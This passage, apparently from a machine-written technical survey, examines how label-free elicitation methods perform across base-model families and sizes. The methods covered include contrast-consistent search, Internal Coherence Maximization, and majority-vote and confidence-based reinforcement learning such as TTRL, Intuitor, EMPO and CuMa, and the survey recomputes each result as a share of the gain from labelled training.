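# How label-free elicitation of language models depends on the base model's family and size

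## What label-free elicitation is and how its success is measured

Label-free elicitation is a group of methods for improving a language model's performance on a task without using correct answers or human judgements for that task. The training signal comes from patterns in the model's internal activations, labels it has produced, or agreement among its own answers. Researchers want these methods because human supervision is expensive and sometimes wrong. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) points out that models can learn to copy the mistakes in human demonstrations, and that good supervision may be impossible to get for models with superhuman abilities. However, the published successes come largely from a few models, especially the Qwen series from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the gains are often smaller on small models or other series.

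### Base models, families and sizes

Developers build a language model in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large and varied body of text. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes pretraining the Qwen3 models on over 30 trillion tokens in a general stage, then on about 5 trillion tokens with a larger share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic text, and finally on hundreds of billions of tokens from long documents.

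Many developers now call the later, more selective part of this process mid-training, though the term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training that uses more specialised data, often code, mathematics and text in instruction format, mixed with some general text. The phase is shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. Qwen3's 5-trillion-token stage roughly fits this description, although the Qwen team counts it as pretraining.

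Instruction tuning comes afterwards and trains the model on requests paired with good replies. The result is called an "instruct" or "chat" model, and the base model is the model before this step. A base model may already have seen instructions during mid-training. In the 100-billion-token mid-training mix of *Olmo 3* (2025), one synthetic mathematics source makes up 10.7% and one collection of instruction data another 5%. The choice of mid-training data can affect later fine-tuning. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, earlier mid-training on mathematics lowered its final loss from 0.942 to 0.851, while mid-training on general instructions left it at 0.942.

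A family is a set of models that one developer trains with largely the same methods and data, and size is the number of parameters, the adjustable weights, usually given in billions ("7B"). Qwen2.5 runs from 0.5B to 72B, as *CausalMix* (2026) notes. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) lists six Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B that use all their parameters on every token, and 1B, 3B, 8B and 70B versions of Meta's Llama. Qwen2.5-Math is a special case within its family because its "base" models have already been trained on a great many machine-written solutions. In *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe how they continued pretraining the 1.5B, 7B and 72B Qwen2.5 base models on over 1 trillion tokens of mathematical text, including exam questions and many question–answer pairs written by earlier Qwen instruct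 models.

Outsiders have the weights of Qwen and Llama but not the training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes both for its OLMo models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) comes with the full training data and thousands of intermediate checkpoints at 7B, 13B and 32B, and Olmo 3 does the same at 7B and 32B. This is why *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods that test whether a given text was in a model's training data, can be built on OLMo 2. Qwen and Llama differ in data, recipe and mid-training, so when their results differ, people outside the two companies usually can't tell which of these is responsible.

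### Eliciting and teaching

Eliciting an ability means getting a model to use what it already has, whereas teaching adds something it lacks. Wen and colleagues argue that pretraining leaves rich representations of concepts such as mathematical correctness and truthfulness, so later training only needs to elicit them. They also built a task on which elicitation has to fail, in which the model compares pairs of poems and the "better" poem is whichever one contains the word "sun". Nothing in pretraining indicates that private preference, and their method did no better than guessing.

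In mathematics, the border between eliciting and teaching is harder to draw. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a 7B mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, found that reinforcement learning raised how often the most frequent of K sampled answers was right, but not how often at least one of the K was right. The DeepSeek team interpreted this to mean that training had made the model favor correct answers it could already produce, and had not added a fundamental capability. The result covers one model on two benchmarks, and the method can miss rare answers, since one that turns up once in ten thousand samples will probably not appear in a sample of 64. Still, it suggests that training with labels may also do little more than elicit. Researchers use the word "sharpening" for a shift of probability onto the answers a model already prefers, which helps only where the preferred answer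 is right.

### Unsupervised probing: contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS looks for a direction in the model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text) that separates true statements from false ones. CCS does not change the model's weights.

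For each yes–no question, say "Are cats mammals?", the experimenter writes one statement $x_i^+$ that answers "Yes" and one statement $x_i^-$ that answers "No", runs both through the model and records the hidden state at the last token. The two sets of hidden states differ in a trivial way, since one set ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". Subtracting from each set its own mean removes most of that difference. A small probe then maps each normalised state $\tilde\phi(x)$ to a number between 0 and 1, $p(x)=\sigma(\theta^{T}\tilde\phi(x)+b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The parameters $\theta$ and $b$ are those that minimise

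$$L_{\text{CCS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+)-(1-p(x_i^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x_i^+),p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big).$$

The squared bracket penalizes probabilities for a statement and its negation that don't add up to 1. Alone, it could be minimized by the useless solution of assigning 0.5 to every statement. The second term rules this out because it is small only when one of the two probabilities is near zero. Assigning zero to every statement would minimize the second term and be equally useless, but the bracket rules that out.

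For a new question, the probe averages $p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$ and answers "Yes" if the result is above 0.5. A probe with true and false swapped fits just as well, so Burns and colleagues scored both readings and reported the higher accuracy. This makes a small use of labels, though they also describe a way to choose between the readings without any. As a ceiling, they trained an ordinary classifier on the same activations with correct labels.

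The main objection to CCS is that any feature that flips between the two members of every pair will satisfy its loss, whether or not that feature is truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) gives a proof that CCS does not optimise for knowledge as such. If that is right, whether the probe finds truth depends on how prominently the base model represents truth compared with everything else that flips.

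### Label-free fine-tuning: Internal Coherence Maximization

The method of Wen and colleagues, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), does change the weights. It fine-tunes a model on labels that the model has produced. Suppose the data are worked solutions to school mathematics problems, each in need of the label True or False. ICM searches for the labelling $D$ with the highest score

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_{i}\log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D).$$

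The sum measures mutual predictability. For each example $x_i$, the other examples go into the prompt with their labels, and the base model $P_\theta$ assigns a probability to the label $y_i$. The sum is high when all the labels follow a single concept that the model can learn from the examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both marked True, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without $I(D)$, marking every solution True would score well.

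A thousand examples allow $2^{1000}$ labellings, so ICM builds one up piece by piece:

1. Give random labels to a few examples (eight often works well) and repair any contradictions among them.
2. Pick an example, with a strong preference for unlabelled ones that stand in a logical relation to examples already labelled, and give it the label that the base model finds most probable in the light of the others.
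3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and keep the best-scoring pair.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score changes by a negative amount $\Delta$, keep it anyway with probability $\exp(\Delta/T)$, where the "temperature" $T$ falls as the search goes on.
5. Repeat, and finally fine-tune the model on the labels.

Step 2 can return to an example that already has a label, so early mistakes can be corrected. People still supply the task description and the rule for what counts as a contradiction. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account by Wen, Ankner and colleagues for Anthropic's alignment blog, adds that ICM fails on long inputs because many examples have to fit into one prompt. The formula makes ICM depend on the base model, because a model that learns poorly from examples in its prompt will produce poor labels.

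### Label-free reinforcement learning: votes, confidence and GRPO

ICM fixes its labels before training starts. In label-free RL the reward changes along with the model. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, whose title stands for test-time reinforcement learning, sample 64 answers to each question, extract the final result from each, and let the most frequent result $\hat y$ stand in for the correct one. The majority-vote reward for an answer $y_i$ is then

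$$r(y_i)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y_i=\hat y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Despite the name, the winning answer needs no majority. Twenty votes out of 64 suffice if the rest scatter.

Voting requires answers short and uniform enough to compare. Confidence rewards do without that. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which rewards an output $o$ to a question $q$ for its self-certainty:

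$$r(o)=\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid q,o_{<t})\big).$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model's probability distribution over the next token, $U$ is the distribution that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart the two are. The reward is zero when the two are the same and grows as the model's distribution becomes more peaked. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) instead rewards low entropy, where entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) write this reward as $-\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_t H\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid q,o_{<t})\big)$ in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*. It too is highest when the model puts all its probability on one token at each step, whatever that token is.

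An algorithm has to turn such rewards into changes of the weights. Both Zuo and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath*. For each question GRPO samples a group of answers, scores them, and computes for each answer an advantage

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

In an invented group of eight answers, five end in 12. Majority vote gives each of those five a reward of 1 and each of the other three a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so the advantage is about +0.77 for each majority answer and about −1.29 for each of the others. GRPO raises the probability of every token in the majority answers and lowers it for every token in the others. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move a token's probability, and a penalty keeps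 the model close to a reference copy of itself. If all eight answers agree, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the advantage term.

This arithmetic does not depend on 12 being correct. Training with labels differs only in that the reward of 1 goes to answers that match the answer key. Spurious rewards, which are random, wrong or based on format alone, can replace these rewards as a control to test whether the content of the reward matters at all. The danger specific to self-assigned rewards is collapse, when the reward keeps rising while accuracy falls.

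### From raw gains to the share of the supervised gain

Three measures of accuracy recur. pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single sampled answer, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct, and majority-vote accuracy, or maj@k, is the proportion of questions on which the most frequent of k answers is correct. If the right answer in the example above is 12, we can add a second question whose right answer is 7. On this question, two samples give 7, four give 9 and two give other numbers. Over the two questions, pass@1 is 44%, maj@8 is 50% and pass@8 is 100%. The gap between 44% and 100% is how much elicitation could improve single-sample accuracy. But majority-vote training would reward the wrong answer, 9, on the second question.

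How much a method raises pass@1 is the figure that papers usually put first, and for comparing base models it is a poor guide. A model may gain little without labels simply because it gains little with them. The share of the supervised gain corrects for this:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{accuracy after label-free training}-\text{starting accuracy}}{\text{accuracy after training with labels}-\text{starting accuracy}}.$$

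Three invented models show the difference.

| Model | Start | Without labels | With labels | Raw gain (points) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% | 65% | 20 | 0.80 |
| B | 20% | 24% | 25% | 4 | 0.80 |
| C | 40% | 50% | 70% | 10 | 0.33 |

B is the failure when judged by raw gain, but it does as well as A when judged by share, and C is then the model for which the missing labels matter. The same problem arises in published results. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, Zuo and colleagues report a rise of 27.3 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 5.4 for the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B. We can't tell from those two numbers whether the vote worked badly for Llama or Llama would have gained little from the true answers as well.

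The share is unstable when its denominator is small. An error of up to one point either way in B's label-free score could put its share anywhere from 0.6 to 1.0. The share is a fair measure only if both runs use the same questions and comparable settings, and if nobody has used labels to pick the label-free run's best checkpoint. A very low starting score also distorts it. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* attributes the near-zero initial scores of some Qwen2.5-Math models to trouble with following instructions. If both runs fix that problem, the resulting gain is added to both the numerator and the denominator and pushes the share towards 1, even if the label-free run doesn't improve the model's mathematical ability.

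With these measures, researchers can test which property of a base model, from Qwen or another family, determines whether label-free training recovers most of the supervised gain, and whether that property grows with scale. Theory does not yet answer these questions. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is no formal framework for when self-generated labels are reliable. The property could be memorised benchmark answers, existing skill at the task, reasoning habits from the pretraining text, or confidence that tracks correctness. Part of the pattern may also come from the training algorithm and the way researchers measure gains. If the model has memorised answers to old benchmarks, its gains there would give no reason to expect success on new problems, but there would be good reason to expect it if confidence tracks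 correctness more closely as models grow.

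## How label-free reinforcement learning fares across model families and sizes

Computing the share of the supervised gain at several sizes requires training the same models with and without labels, which few researchers do. Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025) did it for four Qwen2.5 base models in *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*. They trained each model with correct labels, with TTRL's majority-vote reward and with Intuitor's self-certainty reward, using the same training setup. They tested the models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems, and on four other benchmarks. On MATH-500, the majority vote did almost as well as the labels for the models with 1.5B parameters or more, but it reduced the 0.5B model's score to zero.

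### Qwen2.5 from 0.5B to 7B

The accuracies below are Roy and colleagues' MATH-500 results in per cent, and the shares follow from them.

| Size | Start | With labels | Majority vote | Share | Intuitor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.4 | 33.8 | 0.0 | −2.25 | 20.8 | −0.25 |
| 1.5B | 3.8 | 57.4 | 53.6 | 0.93 | 47.0 | 0.81 |
| 3B | 54.2 | 64.4 | 63.8 | 0.94 | 59.6 | 0.53 |
| 7B | 58.2 | 73.8 | 73.6 | 0.99 | 72.2 | 0.90 |

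A negative share means that label-free training made the model worse. The table supports a break somewhere between 0.5B and 1.5B, but for the majority vote, the differences among the three larger models are too small to show a trend. One question is worth 0.2 points, so at 7B the scores from majority-vote training and training with labels differ by a single question. The paper's text also gives the 7B majority-vote score as 74.6, not 73.6, which would raise the share to 1.05.

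Even that break is less clear than it looks, because the 1.5B model's starting score of 3.8% on MATH-500 may understate its ability. The 0.5B model starts at 23.4%, and the 1.5B model scores 55.3% on GSM8K before any training, so it can hardly lack the mathematics. Roy and colleagues don't explain the low score, but perhaps the scoring program couldn't read the format of the model's answers. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which produced repetitive nonsense when given chat-style prompts and scored 9.0% on MATH-500 and 0.2% on GSM8K. If much of the 53.6-point supervised gain comes from fixing a problem like this, the share of 0.93 overstates how well the vote works. For example, if the model's real starting level were 40%, the share would be 13.6/17.4, or 0.78.

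Results on the other benchmarks are more mixed. On GPQA, which has multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, training with labels raises the 7B model's accuracy from 27.8% to 37.9%, while training with the vote raises it only to 31.3%, or 0.35 of the gain from labels. Intuitor lowers accuracy on GSM8K at all four sizes. The 3B model loses the most percentage points, falling from 73.3% to 26.6%. Training with labels also lowers that model's accuracy, to 66.5%, so there is no supervised gain to recover.

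Zhao and colleagues got the opposite result when they trained the same 3B base model with the same reward. GSM8K accuracy rose from 67.3% to 79.2%, compared with 82.6% when training with labels, so the label-free run achieved 0.78 of the gain from labels. Because both label-free runs start from the same base model, something in the prompts, the training settings or the scoring must explain why their results disagree. A difference between two base models in one paper could have the same kind of cause.

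### Why the smallest model collapses

Roy and colleagues counted the 0.5B model's correct answers early in training and found that often none of the samples for a question were correct. Training with labels can withstand this because when none of eight samples is correct, every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the question contributes nothing to the model's update.

A vote, on the other hand, always has a winner, and GRPO gives each winning sample a larger advantage when fewer samples share the winning answer. If two of the eight samples agree on a wrong answer and the other six all differ, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two matching samples each get an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all eight differ, the sample code in Zuo and colleagues' TTRL paper still picks one of the tied answers, which gets an advantage of +2.65.

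This arithmetic weakens an argument that Zuo and colleagues make for voting on hard questions. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, the vote initially picked the right answer for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct because the wrong answers were scattered. When a wrong answer wins the vote, every other wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of 0, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". They conclude that a weaker model may even receive more accurate rewards. But the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's predictions, and a wrong answer that wins with that share gets an advantage of about +2.2, against −0.4 for every other answer. Training can therefore push hardest toward a wrong answer even when most of the rewards are correct. How often the winning answer is right seems to matter more than how many rewards are correct, and the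 7B model's 37% may have been high enough while the 0.5B model's rate was too low.

The lack of correct answers probably doesn't fully explain the collapse. A model that solves 23.4% of MATH-500 should produce some correct answers on the easier training problems, and a final score of zero means that it lost those too. The collapsed model's GSM8K accuracy is also hard to believe. It is 26.38%, identical to the untrained model's, even though MATH-500 accuracy fell to zero and GPQA accuracy to 7.6%.

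A lack of long chains of reasoning is a poor explanation for why small models fail. The 7B model's answers grew longer during training and the 0.5B model's did not, but the 1.5B model improved greatly with answers about as short as the 0.5B model's.

The difficulty of the training problems had a clearer effect. When Roy and colleagues trained the 0.5B model on only the two easiest of five difficulty levels, its MATH-500 accuracy held up. Accuracy dropped steeply as they added harder levels, and had nearly collapsed by the fourth. Their remedy, CuMa, therefore sorts the problems into five bins by difficulty and trains on them from easiest to hardest. It ignores any question on which no two sampled answers agree, which removes the case of the +2.65 advantage above. It also adds unlabeled problems that another language model writes for each difficulty level.

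CuMa raised the 0.5B model to 32.8% on MATH-500, a share of 0.90, compared with −2.25 for plain voting. At 7B it scored 74.0%, about the same as plain voting. Roy and colleagues also removed the components in turn. The 0.5B model reached 30.7% without the masking of undecided questions, 24.5% without the extra problems, and 20.1% without the curriculum. They describe the second drop as a further one, which suggests that the removals were cumulative. If so, the last figure should be for plain majority voting, but plain majority voting scored 0.0% in the main comparison.

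The fix suggests that label-free RL can work on a 0.5B model, but fails when the problems are too hard for that model. But CuMa also uses outside information, since someone or something has to rank the problems by difficulty. Ranking them takes much less work than supplying the answers, though it may be difficult in a field where nobody knows which problems are easy.

### Models above 8B

Zuo and colleagues tested TTRL on models up to Qwen2.5-32B. The 32B model's average score over AIME 2024, AMC (an easier mathematics competition), MATH-500 and GPQA rose from 32.4% to 51.1%, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 33.8% to 48.5%. They regard this as natural scaling, because larger models should produce more accurate votes. However, the gain is larger at 32B partly because the 32B model starts lower than the 7B model, which is odd for a model with over four times as many parameters, and it finishes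 only 2.6 points higher. Without a labelled run at 32B, we can't tell whether voting recovered a larger or smaller share of the available gain than it did at 7B.

Labelled training runs exist for 14B models. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced EMPO (Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization), a softer version of majority voting. EMPO groups the sampled answers by meaning and rewards each answer with the proportion of samples in its group. If five of eight answers mean the same thing, each of the five earns 5/8, and a lone answer earns 1/8. EMPO also skips questions on which the answers vary too much or already agree. For free-form questions, where simple rules can't tell whether two answers match, a separate 1.5B model decides.

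Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models of three sizes on questions from many subjects and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that also covers many subjects. They also tested the untrained models with five worked examples in the prompt, to measure how well the models perform when shown what kind of answer to give. In the table, the first share is measured from the ordinary starting score and the second from the five-example score.

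| Size | Start | Five examples | EMPO | With labels | Share | Share above five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 6.8 | 35.3 | 34.1 | 35.2 | 0.96 | no supervised gain |
| 7B | 32.1 | 46.8 | 50.1 | 54.5 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| 14B | 32.7 | 51.4 | 58.8 | 59.6 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The share of the improvement that EMPO recovers shows no trend with size when measured from the models' ordinary starting scores. Five examples in the prompt help the 3B model as much as either kind of training, so no improvement remains at that size when measured from the five-example score. Some improvement remains at 7B and 14B, and EMPO recovers more of it at 14B. This is the best evidence in these results that scale helps, though it comes from only two models. Zhao and colleagues also tried Intuitor on Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B and report consistent gains.

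*Label-Free Steering* (Vakada, Li and Ji, 2026) still studies majority-vote training only on 7B Qwen2.5 models, four in all. Full training raised the base model Qwen2.5-7B from 45.9% to 77.0% on MATH-500, a gain of 31.1 points. For the same model and the same kind of reward, Roy and colleagues report a gain of 15.4 points (from 58.2% to 73.6%), and Zuo and colleagues report 20.0 points (from 60.5% to 80.5%). The gains differ mostly because the papers report different starting scores.

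Vakada and colleagues also found that voting over the untrained model's answers already gives 73.4%, so training added less than four points. When they froze the whole model and trained only about 100,000 added parameters, it still reached 76.7%. Such a small change to a 7B model is more likely to bring out abilities than to create them.

### Llama, Mistral and other families

In the most often quoted failure, Zhang and colleagues could train Qwen2.5 base models with EMPO but not Llama 3 base models. The Qwen models gave fairly consistent answers from the first steps, while the Llama models' answers were so inconsistent that training never converged. Zhang and colleagues suspect the pretraining data, arguing that question–answer pairs from earlier Qwen instruct models had already taught the Qwen2.5 base models to follow instructions. On this view, Llama needs supervised fine-tuning before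 RL can start.

As evidence, Zhang and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5 base models follow the instruction to put the final answer in a box and score well above chance on MMLU-Pro. That is true of the 7B and 14B models, but the 3B model scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing on questions with ten options. EMPO still trained it successfully, so following instructions well at the start can't be a strict requirement. It is also unclear whether Llama failed because it was trained without labels. Zhang and colleagues write that Llama 3 models need fine-tuning before this kind of RL, but they report no labelled run on a Llama base model, so the failure may reflect a problem with RL on Llama base models in general.

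Their results on instruction-tuned Llama models support this suspicion. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, EMPO raised Llama 3.2 3B Instruct from 20.8% to 26.3%, and RL with labels raised it to 27.0%. EMPO's gain was only 5.5 points, but that is a 0.89 share of the gain with labels. The 1B model rose from 9.6% to 11.0% with EMPO and only to 10.5% with labels, although a single AIME question accounts for almost half of EMPO's gain. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, EMPO gained 17.4 points and slightly outperformed RL with labels. Llama gained far fewer points than Qwen, but the 3B model's share was nearly as high because it improved much less from RL both with and without labels.

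Zuo and colleagues cover the widest range of model families. They train on the MATH-500 test questions without the answers, so the scores below measure how well a model adapts to those 500 problems.

| Model | Before | After TTRL | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.7 | 73.0 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.7 | 83.4 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5 | 80.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.8 | 83.2 | 27.4 |
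| Qwen3-8B (post-trained) | 82.3 | 89.3 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 43.9 | 61.6 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 48.6 | 63.7 | 15.1 |
| Mistral Nemo Instruct | 40.8 | 51.0 | 10.2 |
| Ministral 8B Instruct | 52.4 | 57.8 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B Instruct | 42.3 | 52.4 | 10.1 |

TTRL works on models outside the Qwen family. But every non-Qwen model in the table had already been instruction-tuned, so these results don't show whether TTRL would improve a Llama or Mistral base model. Zuo and colleagues compare TTRL with labelled training only for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where training on the test questions with their answers did hardly better than training on the majority vote. For the other families, we therefore can't work out what share of the gain from labelled training TTRL achieves. On harder problems, the gains outside Qwen were often small. On AIME 2024, Mistral Nemo fell from 0.8% to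 0 and DeepSeekMath rose by 0.6 points. One exception was a Llama 8B model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the output of its reasoning model R1, which rose from 51.7% to 69.2%.

The two largest gains in the table belong to Qwen2.5-Math, and they probably overstate how much mathematical ability the vote elicited. Before training, the 1.5B model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 and 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones, although a measure of mathematical ability should be higher on easier problems. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens before training, close to the limit of 3,072, and 624 afterward. A model that keeps writing until it reaches the limit can improve its score a great deal by learning to stop. The gain shrank from 45.4 points on the easiest level to 16.8 on the hardest, which Zuo and colleagues attribute to the model's lack of prior knowledge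 on hard problems. Part of the difference may instead arise because ending an answer properly is enough to solve an easy problem but not a hard one.

There is less evidence on confidence rewards outside Qwen. Zhao and colleagues report that Intuitor remained effective on Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2. In their tests of alternative rewards, entropy minimization collapsed catastrophically while Intuitor improved steadily, so a result for one confidence reward may not apply to another.

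In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) report a result for RENT, the low-entropy reward from *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. AI judges compared the trained model's replies to everyday requests with those of the original Instruct model. The trained model won 50.5% of the comparisons, which amounts to no change. This result should be treated with caution because the paper's limitations section says that RENT was not run. The judges' verdicts are also hard to reconcile. The original Instruct model beat the Llama base model 92.8% of the time, but the RENT-trained model did so only 67.0% of the time, even though the two were about equal when compared directly.

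### How long training lasts before it collapses

A final score depends on when training stops, and most of the results so far come from fairly short runs or small sets of questions. To study longer runs, He and colleagues used the majority-vote reward to train 11 Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5B to 8B parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They tracked "reward accuracy", the proportion of samples for which the vote gives the same reward as the answer key would. It falls to zero for a question when all the samples agree on one wrong answer, because every sample then earns a reward of 1 instead of 0.

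Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, collapsed by about step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200. He et al. conclude that Qwen is fundamentally more stable. But the Llama model has more than five times as many parameters, and larger models collapsed sooner in their experiments, so size may account for part of the gap.

Supervised fine-tuning delayed collapse in the Llama family but did not prevent it. The base model collapsed first, followed by a version with extra training on mathematics, then one with supervised fine-tuning, and finally the official Instruct model. In the Qwen family, a fine-tuned model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout. DeepSeek had trained it on worked solutions from its much stronger R1 model. Ordinary instruction tuning gave no comparable protection. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum of 1.0 by step 180 for both Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct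 and its base model, while it stayed between 0.3 and 0.6 for the distilled model and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Training in mathematical reasoning therefore seems to protect a Qwen model more than training to follow instructions does.

In both pairs of models compared, the smaller model stayed stable longer, contrary to the usual view that label-free RL gets better with scale. Qwen3-1.7B stayed stable considerably longer than Qwen3-4B. Among the OctoThinker models, which are Llama base models with extra mid-training on mathematics, the 3B version lasted about 40 steps longer than the 8B version. He et al. suggest, but did not test, that a larger model has more capacity to fit the errors in its own votes and so reaches a degenerate solution faster. Alternatively, a larger model's samples may agree more often to begin with, so it would take less training to make them all identical. Two pairs of models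 are also limited evidence for an effect of size.

These findings are compatible with those of Roy and colleagues, whose larger models gained as much without labels as they would have with them. Roy and colleagues measured the gain after one pass through the training problems, while He and colleagues measured how long a model can train before the gain turns into a loss. A large model may gain more than a small one and still start to get worse sooner.

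Some evidence for the higher climb also comes from He and colleagues, who compared single answers from TTRL-trained Qwen2.5-Math models with the untrained models' vote over 1,024 samples. The trained model was ahead by 11.6 points at 1.5B and 17.3 points at 7B. They label these figures AIME 2024, but the trained models' scores, 48.9% and 68.1%, are exactly those that Zuo and colleagues report for AMC, so the label is probably a mistake.

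Whether a higher peak in accuracy or a longer period before collapse matters more depends on whether developers can tell when to stop training. A developer with an answer key for a few hundred problems can stop at the peak, so an early collapse does no harm. Without an answer key, the developer can't measure accuracy and can see only that the samples agree more and more, which also happens when training goes well. He and colleagues found that runs on very small sets of problems can reach full agreement without collapsing. A longer safe period may therefore matter more than a higher peak when developers have no labels at all.

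The step counts do not transfer between setups. He et al. caused collapse within 20 steps by using a very small batch for each update, so the figure of step 40 for Llama applies only to that model under their settings. The order of the models should be more reliable than the step counts.

### When another model supplies the reward

Every reward discussed so far comes from the model under training, so a base model with inconsistent answers gets a poor signal. Gorbett and Shirazi removed that dependence by taking the reward from a second model, the verifier, whose weights stay fixed. They call it cross-model entropy. For the token $y_{i,t}$ at position $t$ of answer $i$ to a prompt $x$, the reward is

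$$r_{i,t}=\log \pi_\phi\big(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t}\big),$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the verifier's probability for that token given what came before. The reward is high when the verifier would have expected the answer, and GRPO compares the answers to each prompt position by position. Like a confidence reward, it needs no vote, so it also works for open-ended requests.

Researchers trained small models from four families, using a 4B-class instruction-tuned Gemma model from Google as the verifier. Two AI judges then compared each model's replies to 805 prompts before and after training. A win rate of 50% for the trained model means no change.

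| Model trained | Stage | Win rate against its starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | base | 71.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | base | 61.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | base | 55.0% |
| OLMo 2 1B | supervised fine-tuning | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | instruct | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | instruct | 52.5% |

All six models improved, including a Llama base model and a Qwen model of the same size as one that majority voting had badly degraded on a different task. With 805 prompts, the two instruct models' gains could be due to chance. Among the base models, Qwen again gained the most and Llama the least.

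A control experiment makes the Llama result look weaker still. When Gorbett and Shirazi replaced the verifier with a network of random weights, Qwen2.5-0.5B still won 55.8% of comparisons against its starting model, slightly more than the Llama base model won with a real verifier. They ran no such control on Llama, so part or all of its gain might have nothing to do with what the verifier preferred. The verifier clearly mattered for Qwen, since every real verifier beat the random one and stronger verifiers generally did better. Qwen2.5-0.5B won 63.0% of comparisons when it served as its own verifier and 70.0% with the best outside verifier.

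Cross-model entropy is label-free only in that nobody labels the training prompts. The Gemma verifier was instruction-tuned, and Gorbett and Shirazi show that maximizing the reward pulls the trained model's distribution towards the verifier's, apart from a term for the trained model's own entropy. The method may therefore be closer to teaching than to eliciting. It can improve a weak base model when a more capable model is available, but it doesn't help a model that is already the strongest available.

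## How unsupervised probing and label-free fine-tuning fare across models

Probing and ICM need less from a base model than label-free RL does. In RL, the model has to write a whole solution that ends in a readable answer, and with a majority-vote reward, its samples also have to agree often enough for the vote to be informative. In probing and ICM, the experimenter supplies the statements, and the model only has to separate true ones from false ones. This may be why many of the best ICM results come from Llama base models, even though EMPO training never converged on that family.

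### CCS on six early models

In 2022, Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models that predate both Llama and Qwen. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are encoders, which read text but don't generate it. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 combine an encoder with a decoder that generates text, and GPT-J has only a decoder, like today's base models. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over ten datasets of questions with two possible answers. The zero-shot column gives the accuracy of the model's own answers without examples, with the threshold set so that the model gives each answer half the time. The share is calculated using this accuracy as the starting score.

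| Model | Zero-shot | CCS | Probe with labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 | −0.14 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 | 0.22 |
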